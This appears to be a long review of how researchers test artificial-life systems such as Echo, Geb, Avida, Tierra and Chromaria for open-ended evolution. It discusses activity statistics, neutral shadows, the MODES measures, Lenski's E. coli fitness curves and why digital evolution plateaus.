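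The words "positive" and "unbounded" have exact meanings here. A statistic f is positive if its average over the whole run stays above zero as the run gets longer:

lim (t→∞) of (1/t) ∫₀ᵗ f(s) ds > 0.

It is unbounded if its highest value so far keeps pace with time:

lim (t→∞) of max f ÷ t > 0.

The second definition excludes some systems whose diversity never stops growing. If diversity grew as the square root of time, for example, √t ÷ t would shrink towards zero, so the system would count as bounded. Both definitions also describe infinite runs, but researchers can observe only finite ones. A researcher who calls a system unbounded is therefore judging that an observed trend will continue, and fitting curves to longer runs can reverse that judgment.

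Maley notes in *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution* that every system's diversity has a limit. Life on Earth can't have more species than the planet has molecules, and the real limit is surely far lower. Maley therefore counts a system as open-ended if its diversity keeps growing until it approaches its limit. On this view, life on Earth qualifies because its diversity is still growing, while Tierra runs out of room to grow almost immediately.

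### The fossil record against Echo

Bedau and colleagues applied the test to Echo, which they considered an especially promising candidate. Echo is a simulated world that the computer scientist John Holland designed to show natural selection creating complex structures. Its agents carry strings of letters, and the letters are also the world's resources. Some of the strings determine whether two agents that meet will fight, trade or mate. An agent can reproduce once it has gathered enough letters to copy its strings.

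The components were whole genotypes. Bedau and colleagues varied the mutation rate, the chance that nearby agents interact, and the amount of resources that agents use up to stay alive.

With mutation near zero, Echo usually held a single genotype, whose activity rose by one at every time step. The raw mean activity therefore grew without limit, but it grew just as fast in the shadow, so subtracting the shadow's mean left nothing. With mutation near its maximum, almost every child had a new genotype, so useful genotypes disappeared before they could spread, and Echo again matched its shadow. Echo also showed no adaptive activity when interactions were rare and the tax was low.

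Echo showed adaptation at mutation rates between about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 per position in the string, with frequent interactions and a moderate tax. At these settings, new and mean activity were well above the shadow's. But diversity levelled off at every setting, so Echo never got beyond the bounded class.

For the natural world, Bedau and colleagues used two fossil catalogues. Benton's covers 7,111 families from all kingdoms of life, and Sepkoski's covers 3,358 families of marine animals. Both give the geological stage in which each family first and last appears. Stages vary widely in length, so the researchers converted them into millions of years, and a family that had existed for 50 million years had an activity of 50. Their analysis starts at the Cambrian explosion, more than 500 million years ago, because earlier fossils are scarce.

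The number of families fell sharply in mass extinctions, such as the one that ended the age of the dinosaurs, but rose over the long term. New families kept appearing while the mean activity of those alive levelled off, which put the fossil record in the unbounded class. Bedau and colleagues suspected that no artificial system of the time belonged in that class, and *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* reports that Tierra did not. Some artificial systems did qualify later, including Channon's Geb and some of Maley's toy models. Maley took this as a sign that the criteria were incomplete.

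The finding that Echo's innovation stays within bounds is well supported, because it held across the full range of all three settings and the runs were compared with a shadow. But the runs used a world with a single site and a fixed supply of resources, which limits the number of agents and therefore of genotypes. With that limit, Echo could hardly have passed the test for diversity, however much its agents innovated.

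The evidence that the fossil record is unbounded is weaker, because nobody can rerun the history of life with random selection to produce a shadow for comparison. Bedau and colleagues argued that the record is already filtered, because a badly adapted family would probably die out before leaving a trace. They therefore placed the band for new activity at the bottom of the scale. But diversity can grow without adaptation. Maley built a model in which organisms spread across an empty grid, mutating at every birth, with no selection. Its diversity rose throughout the run, and only a comparison with its shadow showed that none of the increase was adaptive.

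Recent fossils are also known to be more plentiful than old ones, so diversity would seem to rise even if it had been constant. This bias affects the statistic that separated the fossil record from Echo. Bedau and colleagues acknowledged the problem and left it for later work.

### What the choice of component decides

The comparison also used genotypes as the components for Echo but taxonomic families for the fossils. A family can outlast many of the genotypes within it. Bedau and colleagues accept that a system may fall into different classes at different levels, and Dolson and colleagues advise care when comparing systems with different components.

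Suppose a population has two genotypes, one with genes p and q and the other with r and s. Mating produces an organism with p and r, and its descendants take over because the two genes work well together. A researcher would find a new component that lasts by counting genotypes, but not by counting genes or families, because p and r were there already and all the organisms still belong to the same family.

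Counting genes would thus miss a real innovation, which Bedau and Packard describe as a false negative. They also describe the opposite error, using the example of introns, the parts of a chromosome between the stretches that code for proteins. They treat introns as having no adaptive value, so if only the introns were changing, a researcher who counted every piece of DNA could find plenty of activity in a population that was not adapting. Channon therefore counts a gene as present only while organisms are using it.

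Tracking genotypes avoids the problem with combinations, but a mutation that makes no difference to an organism still creates a new genotype, whose activity starts at zero. If such mutations are common, a successful design can spread through the population without any single genotype lasting long enough to enter the band.

Counting families has the opposite weakness, because a family can persist while every species in it is replaced, so the count doesn't reflect that turnover. Bedau and colleagues would have preferred to count species, but they used families because those records are much more complete. The family data are good enough to show trends lasting from about five million to tens of millions of years.

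*TerraLingua* points out that nobody can list truly new kinds of things in advance, which is a problem for any choice of component. Bedau and colleagues call this the emergence problem, and reply that a major innovation usually shows up at several levels. For example, someone counting cell types would have seen a burst of activity when multicellular life began, even without a category for animals or plants.

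## When the tests pass the wrong systems

Channon's *Passing the ALife test* (2001) reported that Geb, a simulated world, had reached the unbounded class, which Channon considered a first for an artificial system. The paper also gave two reasons not to trust the result. Researchers have since disagreed about how to repair the activity test and how easily an uninteresting system can still pass it.

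### Geb's first pass

Geb is a 20-by-20 grid in which each square can hold one agent. Every agent has a small neural network, which takes its inputs from the networks of nearby agents and can trigger five actions: mate with the agent in front, kill it, turn left, turn right, or move forward. The agent's genes are a string of ones and zeros containing rules for growing the network. Geb has no goal and no rewards. Whether an agent leaves descendants depends on what it and the other agents do, so when one lineage improves, conditions change for the rest.

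In every run, the first species to dominate turned in tight circles while trying to mate and kill at the same time. Its members used one another's signals to keep moving. Then "rebels" evolved, which could turn to face these agents and hold their direction while attacking. Channon could not work out what most later agents were doing because their networks were too complicated, and so used activity statistics to check whether evolution was still producing anything new.

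Channon treated the growth rules in use, rather than whole genotypes, as components. To limit the effect of harmless mutations, Channon counted only the parts of each rule where a mutation usually does damage. Geb holds at most 400 agents, with at most 20 nodes in each network, so the number of these components could not grow without limit. Geb could therefore qualify only if their mean activity grew without limit. Bedau and colleagues had acknowledged in a footnote that a system could qualify this way.

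Channon ran Geb twenty times, each time with a neutral shadow, and recorded which components were present every 1,000 time steps. The run described in detail lasted six million steps and included more than 580 million reproductions. The activity curves for Geb and its shadow crossed at an activity of about 142,000, but by the end of the run many shadow components had reached that level by luck. Channon therefore set a higher band for new activity, from 280,000 to 320,000. In the last million steps, less than 3.5% of the shadow's activity counts were above the bottom of the band, while about 27% of Geb's were above the top.

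Total and mean activity rose much faster in Geb than in the shadow. New activity stayed positive in Geb, while the shadow had only occasional blips. These results put Geb in the test's unbounded class.

Three of the twenty runs went differently. Two populations almost died out. In the third, a mutation that made agents turn and attack but never mate seems to have spread. Channon blamed the small population in all three cases, and showed that a few agents from any other run could quickly displace the third population. That explanation is reasonable, but it limits the claim to what Geb can do rather than what it does reliably.

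### Resetting the shadow and using the median

Channon's main concern was that the shadow drifts away from Geb. It starts out identical, but after millions of steps of random selection its genes have little in common with Geb's. For example, Geb's components are probably more similar to one another, so a mutation in one is more likely to produce another component that lasts. The difference between the two populations then reflects their separate histories as well as the effect of selection.

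The other problem was using the mean, which a single long-lived component can raise without limit. Suppose a population always has ten components. One never dies and gains one unit of activity each step, while the other nine each have an activity of 5 at any moment. After 1,000 steps the mean is (1,000 + 45) ÷ 10, or 104.5, and after 10,000 steps it is 1,004.5. The median stays at 5, which better describes the typical component. Channon therefore proposed requiring the median to grow without limit.

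On the original data, this stricter rule did not improve Geb's result. The median rose in both Geb and the shadow, but the difference between them appeared to level off. Channon did not trust this result either, because it depended on the same drifting shadow. A later account of the run calls the trend too unclear for a firm conclusion.

The repair replaces the shadow with a copy of Geb's population after every snapshot. Both populations then run for 1,000 steps, with random selection in the shadow, and Channon compares them one component at a time. A component gains a point if it is present only in Geb, loses a point if it is present only in the shadow, and otherwise keeps its score. If a component is present in Geb at ten snapshots in a row but the shadow loses it in four of those intervals, its raw activity is 10 and its normalised activity is 4, because random selection also kept it the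 other six times.

This also gives a simpler way to recognise a new adaptation. A component that makes no difference to survival should gain and lose points equally often, so the most negative score in a run indicates how far a score can move by chance in either direction. No score fell as low as −30 in twenty new runs, so Channon set the threshold at 30. A component counts as new only once, at the snapshot where its score first reaches the threshold.

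With these changes, Geb passed again. Normalised total, mean and median activity all kept growing in the typical run, and new activity was positive. Channon argues that this isn't just a by-product of genes getting longer. If selection were random in Geb as well as in the shadow, the genes could still lengthen, but each component's score would fluctuate around zero.

A quarter of the new runs failed. Three ended in near-extinction, and two stagnated when the only remaining species stopped reproducing. The revised result is still much better evidence than the original, because every comparison starts from two identical populations. But the result is hard to check by observation, because nobody can tell what Geb's later agents have invented.

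Channon shares this concern in *A procedure for testing for Tokyo Type 1 Open-Ended Evolution* (2024). "Tokyo Type 1" is the field's label for evolution that keeps producing interesting new kinds of entities and interactions. By then, Geb was still the only self-contained artificial system to have passed the revised test. Channon would like to see other systems pass whose new behaviours people can observe directly, partly because watching them might reveal a flaw in the statistics.

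### How easily the test can be fooled

Stout and Spector felt that earlier work had not done enough to rule out false passes. In *Validation of evolutionary activity metrics for long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2005), they applied the test's statistics to "intuitively unlifelike" systems and tried to get one into the unbounded class. As Channon describes the experiments, some populations changed only by random drift, some evolved under a fixed rule for scoring success, and others evolved under simple or more complex rules that changed at regular intervals. None of the systems passed. Stout and Spector concluded that the test had so far proved robust, and they considered the component-by-component comparison with a reset shadow particularly important.

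Stout and Spector's results also suggest why passing is hard. With simple scoring rules, they found a trade-off between innovation and persistence. Under a fixed rule, a population can keep its good solutions but eventually faces little pressure to find new ones. If the rule keeps changing, that pressure remains, but the old solutions lose their value. Getting both would take a rule that always requires something new while keeping earlier adaptations useful, and they doubted that any simple rule could do this.

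Channon thinks these experiments support the test, but Dolson and colleagues think it is relatively easy to build a system that reaches the top class without being what researchers mean by open-ended. They cite Maley's toy models. In the best example, parasites spread over a grid of hosts. Each parasite and each host is a string of 32 bits, and a parasite's fitness is the number of bits that match its host's. The hosts never change. A new parasite can take over a neighbouring square if it would match the host there at least as well as the current parasite does.

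Maley found that diversity, mean activity and new activity all rose in this model, and classed it as unbounded. But he thought nobody would be satisfied with it as an open-ended system, partly because its products would never surprise anyone. The parasites only get better at copying strings that were there from the start.

Channon disputes that the model passed, because its new activity was lower than its shadow's. Maley expected the curves to cross if the run continued, since the model's was rising and the shadow's was falling. In a second model, where the hosts evolved too, new activity was higher than the shadow's but mean activity was lower. Channon also objects that Maley examined both models only while they were still filling their grids. Maley did this deliberately because of how he defined open-endedness, so this part of the disagreement is about what the term means.

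Maley used the original test, with a shadow that drifts, and Stout and Spector used the revised one, so their results don't contradict each other. But Dolson and colleagues see a flaw in the revised test too. Suppose 51 of a population's 100 components are so useful that selection preserves them unchanged, while the other 49 keep replacing one another without accumulating anything. The median component is one of the preserved 51, so median activity grows forever. The system passes because the other 49 can supply the positive new activity.

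Resetting the shadow would not prevent this. Random selection would sometimes lose the preserved components, so their normalised scores would keep rising. The components are useful, but the population has stopped improving on them. Dolson and colleagues describe this case but do not build it, so the weakness in the revised test is theoretical. The original test's faults, by contrast, appeared in Geb's data. The case is still a reason to check which components produce a pass before trusting the result.

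### The MODES measures

Other researchers have questioned whether a single test for open-endedness is worth pursuing. Taylor's *The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)* responds to a 2019 paper in which Hintze presented a simple evolving program and claimed it met every proposed requirement. Hintze argued that researchers should focus on defining complexity and diversity properly.

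Dolson and colleagues had a related aim with the MODES toolbox (Measurements of Open-ended Dynamics in Evolving Systems). They treat open-endedness as a matter of degree and want to know which changes bring a system closer to it, so MODES gives four measures instead of a single verdict.

All four measures need a way to remove the many harmful mutants that appear and soon die out. Dolson and colleagues use a persistence filter. They label every organism alive at some moment, and its descendants inherit the label. After *t* generations, they count only the original organisms whose labels are still present. This is simpler than building a shadow, but the researcher must wait *t* generations to know what to count.

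The choice of *t* depends on what the filter should remove. A few generations are enough to remove harmful mutants. Mutants with no effect on fitness can last much longer, until chance leaves the whole population descended from a single earlier individual. In a well-mixed asexual population of *N* individuals without selection, the median time for this is 2*N* generations, or 2,000 generations for 1,000 individuals. Some populations take far longer, so no practical value of *t* can exclude luck completely. But selection shortens the wait, and Dolson and colleagues found that setting *t* equal to the population size was usually adequate. Researchers who compare systems need to use consistent values of *t*, because a shorter filter lets more through and makes any system look more inventive.

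A second filter deals with genotypes that differ only in unimportant ways. Dolson and colleagues disable each position in a genotype in turn and keep only those whose loss reduces fitness, which together form the component. The filter can miss positions that back each other up, because disabling either one alone does no harm. A fragile genotype can therefore seem more complex than a robust one.

The four measures are:

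- **Change:** the number of components that pass the filter now but did not pass at the previous time point.
- **Novelty:** the number that pass now and have never passed before.
- **Complexity:** the largest number of important positions in any component that passes.
- **Ecology:** the diversity of the components that pass, calculated as −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each component's share. Four equally common components score 2. If one has 97% of the total and the other three have 1% each, the score is only 0.24.

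If a population alternates between two genotypes, A and B, change is 1 every time it switches, but novelty is 0 once both have appeared. Measuring novelty can therefore reveal a system that only repeats itself.

Dolson and colleagues first tried the measures on NK landscapes, a standard artificial problem. Each organism is a string of N bits, and the effect of each bit on fitness depends on K of its neighbours. A higher K makes the landscape more rugged, with more peaks where a population can get stuck. The standard setting had 20 bits, K = 3, a population of 200 and a 5% chance of mutation per bit. By the end, change was close to zero and novelty had stopped in all but one run. Complexity reached its maximum of 20 and stayed there. When the researchers lengthened the strings to 100 bits, it rose towards the new limit.

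The researchers then varied the settings and measured the effects in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Doubling the mutation rate increased change by 0.80 and final novelty by 0.3 but reduced complexity by 2.6. No other setting still reliably produced novelty at the end. Penalising organisms for being too similar increased change by 0.63 and ecology by 0.91 but did not increase final novelty, presumably because the population was cycling through genotypes it had already found. Switching between two landscapes every 500 generations caused bursts of change that soon died away.

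The mutation result also shows a weakness of the filter. Dolson and colleagues attribute the extra novelty to drift, because frequent mutation let new lineages survive longer than *t* without being better adapted. This supports Channon's objection to MODES that persistence alone can't replace a shadow when the purpose is to exclude things that persist by luck. Dolson and colleagues accept that the filter lets some drift through, but regard this mainly as an advantage, since drift can contribute to evolution. They suggest that researchers might use both methods.

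One Avida experiment compared a world with no tasks to one that rewarded programs for logical operations, with 30 runs of each world at each population size (500, 1,000 and 2,000). In the world without tasks, change averaged about one, as expected if the best genotype either keeps its place or gives way to a single better one. Novelty was almost the same as change, so the programs were not returning to old solutions. Both measures declined slowly as improvements became harder to find.

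Only complexity differed sharply between the two worlds. In the world without tasks, it rose quickly, fell as programs became more efficient at copying themselves, and then levelled off. In the world with tasks, it was still rising when the runs ended. Measuring novelty alone would have shown little of this difference.

MODES is useful for finding out how a change affects a system, but it can't settle the argument about Geb. Dolson and colleagues acknowledge that their measures don't distinguish bounded evolution from the kind of unbounded evolution that Geb showed, in which the typical component keeps gaining activity while diversity stays limited.

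Stepney and Hickinbotham extend the emergence problem to all fixed measures, because an open-ended system will eventually outgrow any model a measure is based on. They studied Stringmol, an artificial chemistry in which strings of code evolve in an arms race with parasites. *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution* (Channon, Bedau and colleagues, 2024) says that Stepney and Hickinbotham began with a general measure of evolutionary activity and then developed others for particular innovations in Stringmol.

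If they are right, failing a fixed test can't prove that a system has stopped innovating. But a researcher who designs measures after the fact to fit an interesting event is likely to find that something interesting happened. Such measures are better for explaining an innovation than for deciding whether there was one. *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* (2025) cites the continuing debate as a reason to look for more concrete definitions and more robust measures.

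### The Tree of Life Simulation

One attempt at Channon's procedure shows how much the result can depend on the shadow. *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests* (de Pinho and Sinapayen, March 2026) applied the procedure's first three steps to the Tree of Life Simulation (ToLSim). ToLSim's agents live on a 50-by-50 grid, where they move, clone themselves and eat one another. They inherit traits such as speed, lifespan and the energy they give each child, as well as sensors that detect prey whose traits fall within a certain range. An attack succeeds if the attacker has more energy than its prey.

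The researchers treated each value of a trait as a separate gene, so "speed = 3" and "speed = 4" were different genes. They ran the simulation twenty times for two million steps each and left out the agents that the program generates at random, since evolution didn't produce them.

| Statistic | Result in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Raw total activity | Unbounded in 8, bounded in 4, unclear in 8 |
| Normalised total activity | Bounded in all 20 |
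| Normalised median activity | Bounded in all 20 |
| New activity | Mostly zero in all 20 |

The first step of the procedure uses only raw total activity, and ToLSim passed it in 40% of the runs. The third step requires normalised total and median activity to grow without limit and new activity to stay positive. ToLSim failed all three requirements in every run. Without a shadow for comparison, the eight runs with rising totals could have been mistaken for evidence of continuing adaptation.

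Normalised activity fell below zero. De Pinho and Sinapayen suggest that random selection preserves a greater variety of genes, so many components exist only in the shadow population. The scoring rule would then produce negative totals, because a trait value that disappears from the real population loses a point whenever the shadow still has it. If a mutation later recreates the value, it returns with that deficit.

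De Pinho and Sinapayen conclude that ToLSim is probably not open-ended, but they give two other possible explanations for the result. The settings, such as map size, energy supply or the energy needed to stay alive, may be wrong. Genes may also be the wrong component to count, because counting them can miss a successful combination of traits.

They also classified the curves by eye, which they recognise as a limitation. Dolson and colleagues advise against this and recommend fitting mathematical models to the data and checking whether the best-fitting one has a limit. Fitting models might resolve the eight unclear runs in the first step, but it is less likely to change the later result, because all twenty runs failed in the same way. Counting species might change that result, and it looks feasible because plots of the agents' lifespans and energy limits show distinct branches forming over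 time.

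## Why digital evolution plateaus, and how to recognise a plateau

Over the length of an ordinary experiment, a curve that is approaching a ceiling can look like one that will keep rising ever more slowly, because both rise steeply and then slow down. Judging by eye, as de Pinho and Sinapayen did, is a poor way to tell them apart. A better method is to fit two formulas, one with a ceiling and one without, to the early data and check which better predicts the later data. The best-known use of this method is on bacteria, in an experiment that the biologist Richard Lenski began in 1988.

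### Fifty thousand generations of *E. coli*

Lenski founded twelve populations of *E. coli* from one ancestor, and his laboratory has kept them in the same conditions ever since. Each day, researchers move 1% of every culture into fresh medium with only enough glucose for the bacteria to multiply a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 generations. Every 500 generations, they freeze a sample. The bacteria survive freezing, so researchers can thaw the ancestor and grow it in the same flask as its descendants. Fitness, w, is the descendants' growth rate divided by the ancestor's when they grow together, so the ancestor has a fitness of 1.

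In 2013, Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski fitted two formulas to 50,000 generations of these measurements, with t as the number of generations:

- Hyperbolic: w = 1 + at/(t + b)
- Power law: w = (ct + 1)ᵈ

In the hyperbolic formula, a is the total gain available and b is the time it takes to achieve half of it. *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories in the long-term evolution experiment* (Lenski, Wiser and colleagues, 2015) gives the best-fitting values as a = 0.7007, b = 4,431, c = 0.00515 and d = 0.0950. Fitness under the hyperbola therefore levels off at about 1.70. The power law has no upper limit, but its exponent, d, is so small that progress becomes extremely slow. Fitness would reach 2 after about 286,000 generations, or 119 years at the experiment's pace, and 4 after about 420 million, or 175,000 years.

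The hyperbola and the power law both fit the data well and are only about 3% apart at generation 50,000. The power law fits better, but this is weak evidence because the researchers fitted both curves to the same data. In their 2013 analysis, they therefore also fitted both curves to only the early part of the record, such as the first 20,000 generations, and predicted the rest. The power law's predictions were accurate, while the hyperbola consistently predicted too little improvement.

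Lenski and colleagues then tested the formulas on data from 10,000 more generations, which had not been used to fit either one. They ran more than 1,100 contests with nine of the populations. The usual contest no longer worked for the other three, in one case because the population had evolved to live on citrate, another ingredient of the medium. Because the remaining gains were so small, the researchers used a strain from generation 40,000 as the opponent instead of the ancestor. Each contest could then run for three days, which made the results more precise.

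| Generations | Hyperbolic prediction | Power-law prediction | Observed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 to 50,000 | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| 50,000 to 60,000 | 0.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 40,000 to 60,000 | 1.3% | 3.9% | 5.1% |

The hyperbola clearly failed. The power law came much closer, but it also predicted too little over the whole period, by a margin that chance would produce only about 3.5% of the time. The bacteria showed no sign of slowing between the two halves of the period, but nine populations are too few to detect the slight slowdown that the power law predicts.

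In the most recent analysis of the original data, *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, Fink and Manhart (2026) found that the power law still fits better than the hyperbola, whether they measured fitness per generation or per daily cycle of growth. But the margin is narrow: for the measurements from individual populations, the power law accounted for 70.1% of the variation and the hyperbola for 68.2%. The power law's successful predictions are therefore much better evidence for it than its fit. Fink and Manhart also point out that fitness can level off on one of these measures while it keeps rising on the other, so a plateau may depend on the choice of measure.

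No finite experiment can show that fitness will rise forever. Suppose the bacteria follow the power law exactly until they reach a fitness of 3, and then stop improving. At the experiment's pace they would get there in about 8,500 years, and until then their record would look just like that of a population with no ceiling. The experiment has ruled out one ceiling, at 1.70, but a formula with a higher ceiling might fit the data as well as the power law does. Lenski and colleagues therefore conclude that adaptation can continue indefinitely "or at least for a long time".

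### False ceilings in Avida

*The Boundedness Illusion* (Wiser, Dolson and colleagues, 2018) applied the same two formulas to Avida. Ten populations evolved for 200,000 generations in a world that rewarded programs for 77 logic tasks, up to ten times each. In all ten, the curve with a ceiling fitted much better. On the statistical measure used, a difference of 10 counts as very strong support, and the smallest difference was 3,150. These differences overstate the evidence because the measure treats 10,000 successive readings from one population as independent, but the same curve fitted better in every population.

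The ten populations' ceilings ranged from 47 to 97 on a scale where each unit is a doubling of fitness. All ten populations descended from the same ancestor through unbroken chains of working programs, so in principle any program in one population could mutate, step by step, into any program in another. At most one of the ten ceilings could therefore be a real limit.

Wiser and colleagues then started ten new runs from the most common program in each population and continued them for another 200,000 generations. If the ceilings had been real, none of the 100 new runs would have passed them, but 17 did, from five of the ten starting programs. In the most extreme case, the original population had barely improved for more than 100,000 generations, and its fitted ceiling was about 48. One of its new runs reached 73, making it more than 20 million times fitter than that ceiling.

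Avida produces such surprises because its rewards come in large jumps. A program that learns a new task can double its fitness, and performing the task in a loop can raise fitness about a thousandfold. Faster copying brings much smaller gains, which are too small to see on a graph scaled to show the jumps. Four of the new runs looked flat, though one of them had gained more than 35%. On the same graph, the fitness gained by the *E. coli* over 50,000 generations would span less than one unit.

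But the curve with a ceiling usually predicted the new runs better. In five of the ten cases, the runs consistently fell short of even its predictions, and in four others, the runs as a group matched it better than they matched the power law. Wiser (2015) had found power-law growth in both the simplest and the most complex Avida environments, so neither formula holds for Avida in general. A fitted ceiling can predict the next stretch of a run reasonably well and still be wrong about what the system can eventually reach. Comparing several runs helps, because ceilings that differ this widely probably reflect chance events in each run.

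Short runs can also hide an effect. Olson (2013), in *Evolution isn't over until you click stop*, describes simulations of digital animals under several kinds of attack. Random attacks did not seem to favour swarming until Olson ran the simulations for longer and found that they did, very weakly.

### Tasks, padding and lost diversity

A correct forecast doesn't necessarily explain why progress slowed. In the *E. coli* experiment, helpful mutations tend to give smaller advantages to bacteria that are already fit, and lineages with different helpful mutations compete, so some of those mutations disappear. A model with both effects produces a power-law fitness curve. But *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) reports that a slowing fitness curve does little to distinguish between the competing explanations, because some models in which mutations have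 no direct effect on one another also fit it.

*What's holding artificial life back from open-ended evolution?* (Dolson, Vostinar and Ofria) suggests measuring the obstacles to innovation one at a time. In practice, this means changing a suspected cause of the plateau and checking whether innovation resumes.

The Avida populations in *The Boundedness Illusion* more likely stalled because small mutations to their existing programs rarely led to another task than because they ran out of tasks. Avida's task list is fixed, and once programs can do everything on it, only faster copying is left to improve. Rewards do matter, as the comparison of Avida worlds with and without tasks showed. But with 77 tasks and up to ten rewards for each, a program could collect 770 rewards. If each one doubled its fitness, the limit would be 770 on the scale where the best of the new runs reached 75. Performing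 tasks takes processor time, so the practical limit must be lower, but on this rough count most of the rewards were still available.

Tierra has no list of tasks to run out of, but its evolution might have plateaued because the programs were short of space. Standish's experiment is evidence against this, because its programs had plenty of room and grew longer by adding padding, without becoming more complex. Standish sorted the programs into 26 kinds by their behaviour, nine of which first appeared after 2.4 billion instructions. None of those nine had a complexity above 44, compared with 70 for the ancestor.

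Standish's full measure of complexity took nearly eight years of processor time, spread over many machines. A simpler method, which counts the positions in a program where a mutation can change the program's behaviour, took about three hours. It gave 62 for the ancestor and 28 for the 397-instruction program. The count was always lower than the full measure, sometimes by a third or more, but it showed the same lack of growth.

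Loss of diversity is another common explanation for plateaus. Biologists picture designs as points on a landscape, where height represents fitness. If a whole population gathers on one peak, every small change leads downhill, even if there is a higher peak nearby. Dolson and colleagues call the resulting standstill premature convergence and say many evolutionary algorithms suffer from it.

It is less clear that restoring diversity would end a plateau. Penalising similarity in the NK landscapes did not produce more novelty in the end. Each of the 100 new Avida runs started from a single program, with no diversity, yet 17 of them passed their ceilings. Mutation can rebuild diversity, so a population that loses it can sometimes still improve.

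A sign of getting stuck on a peak is that populations with identical settings level off at different heights. The best population reaches a higher level with the same memory, world size and rewards, so a lack of resources can't be the whole reason the others stopped lower down.

### Worlds that organisms cannot enrich

Maley argued that diversity hardly grew in Tierra because most innovations after the first parasites drove the previous species extinct and opened up no unused resources. Those parasites had added a new way of life by living off existing hosts. Artificial worlds typically fill up early and use all the available energy. On Earth, most of the sun's energy still goes unused, which suggests that many ways of life are left to discover.

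Some organisms create these openings themselves. The researchers running the *E. coli* experiment keep conditions constant, but Dolson and colleagues note a case in which lineages specialise in different resources, some of them released by other bacteria.

*Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution through the Artificial Life World of Chromaria* (Soros and Stanley, 2014) introduced Chromaria, an artificial world in which this idea can be tested. Its creatures are circles with coloured patterns, controlled by evolving networks. To reproduce, a creature must find a part of the world that matches its colours and plant itself there. It then becomes part of the scenery, and its colours may give a later creature with a different pattern somewhere to settle.

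Soros proposed that open-ended evolution requires organisms to meet a minimal standard before they reproduce, new kinds of organism to create new ways to meet that standard, and individuals to decide for themselves how to interact with the world. Soros then ran versions of Chromaria that lacked one or another of these conditions and tracked the results with an early form of the MODES measures. The measures of change and novelty depended on the appearance of new species, which Soros identified by their colour patterns. Complexity was the number of elements in a creature's network.

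According to Dolson and colleagues, these experiments gave strong evidence that change and novelty in Chromaria need all three conditions. Soros altered one feature of a single system, so this is better evidence than a comparison between Tierra and life on Earth, which differ in many ways. Innovation suffered when new creatures could no longer create opportunities for others, which is the result most relevant to Maley's argument. Still, the conditions may not be sufficient, and other systems may not need them. The minimal standard could also be too strict or too lenient. *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution* (Soros, Cheney and Stanley, 2016) examines this question.

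Ray extended Tierra across the Internet to give its programs an environment that was already complex. Standish reported in 2002 that Ray's team had evolved programs that remained multicellular despite mutations, but that their complexity had not grown as the team had hoped. A complex environment may do little to make programs more complex if they gain nothing from responding to its complexity.

### Parts that a system cannot express

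Digital evolution may also plateau because the system cannot represent anything truly new. Channon describes three levels of novelty. The first is variation within an existing model, such as flipping a bit in a string. The second changes the model, such as by adding a species to an ecosystem. The third also requires researchers to describe the system in new terms, as when solitary individuals become a colony.

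Maley's parasites, for example, can at best match all 32 bits of their hosts. They can't grow a thirty-third bit, and the rules don't let two parasites combine to do something neither could do alone. A grid a thousand times larger would hold more parasites, but the best possible score would still be 32.

An expressive representation is not enough to prevent a plateau. Avida's programming language can in principle express any computation, but Avida's populations still stall. A limited representation has the least direct evidence of all the proposed causes, partly because it is hard to change how a system represents its organisms without also changing how they mutate, compete and reproduce.

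### Raising the limits in Geb

Limits on memory, population and genome size are easier to test because researchers can raise them, as Dolson and colleagues did when they lengthened the strings in their NK landscapes.

In *Maximum Individual Complexity is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb*, Channon (2019) ran a much larger test on Geb, the only artificial system to have passed the revised activity test. The larger test relies on indefinite scalability, an idea from the computer scientist David Ackley. Every artificial system has limits, but a system is indefinitely scalable if its complexity or diversity keeps increasing, without end, as researchers raise those limits.

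Channon measured an agent's complexity by counting the different genes involved in growing its neural network. In Geb, the length of the world's sides, L, and the maximum number of neurons per agent both limit this number. A world with sides of length L holds at most L² agents. Channon tried lengths of 10, 20, 40 and 80 and neuron limits of 20, 40, 80 and 160, with twenty runs for each of the 16 combinations. Each run included billions of reproductions.

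When Channon raised the limits on both world size and network size in Geb, maximum complexity kept increasing as far as the experiment went. Raising only one limit let complexity approach a ceiling, because the other limit still held it down. An experimenter who had raised only one would have wrongly concluded that more resources could not lift the plateau.

Researchers can test whether limited resources are causing a plateau by raising all the suspected limits together, allowing enough time for evolution to respond, and seeing where the curve levels off. If it levels off higher with each increase, resources were limiting it. If the level stays the same, the rewards, the environment or the representation are more likely causes. The same test would work on an AI agent that rewrites its own code and then stops improving.

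A plateau that resources can lift may still be a serious obstacle. When both of Geb's limits rise in step, with the neuron limit at 2L, complexity follows the formula

maximum complexity ≈ 10.2 + 1.87 × log₂(L/10).

An agent uses about 10 different genes at L = 10 and about 16 at L = 80. Each doubling of both limits adds fewer than two genes, although it allows four times as many agents, each with up to twice as many neurons.

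### Small computers and short runs

Some researchers suspect that digital evolution mostly needs more computing power. *Practical Steps Toward Indefinite Scalability* (2020) cites Channon's result as evidence that available computing at least partly limits what artificial life can produce. Wiser and colleagues make a similar case for more time. Every digital experiment has been brief and tiny compared with evolution on Earth. For hundreds of millions of years all life on Earth had only single cells, and anyone who measured its complexity then would have found a ceiling. Geb's largest world holds 6,400 agents, whereas Earth has between 4 × 10³⁰ and 6 × 10³⁰ bacteria and other simple cells.

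Channon's own figures show that more computing power might add little complexity. In a thought experiment, Channon makes Geb's world a million times longer on each side, with room for 6.4 quadrillion agents, and allows each agent 160 million neurons. If the formula still held, the most complex agent would use about 53 genes. A nematode worm, a mouse and a human each have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, and Geb would need more than 10,000 doublings to reach that number by the same formula. Nobody knows whether the formula would hold so far beyond the experiment, which covered only three doublings. Channon adds that such slow growth need not conflict with the history of life, because Earth has far more microbes than this imaginary world has agents.

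Tierra's padding and Chromaria's dependence on its rules are also evidence against limited computing power as the main cause of plateaus. Faster machines are not an easy remedy either. *Practical Steps Toward Indefinite Scalability* explains that individual processors have gained little speed since the early 2000s, and that most new computing power comes from running many of them in parallel. An artificial world can benefit only if it can spread across those processors.

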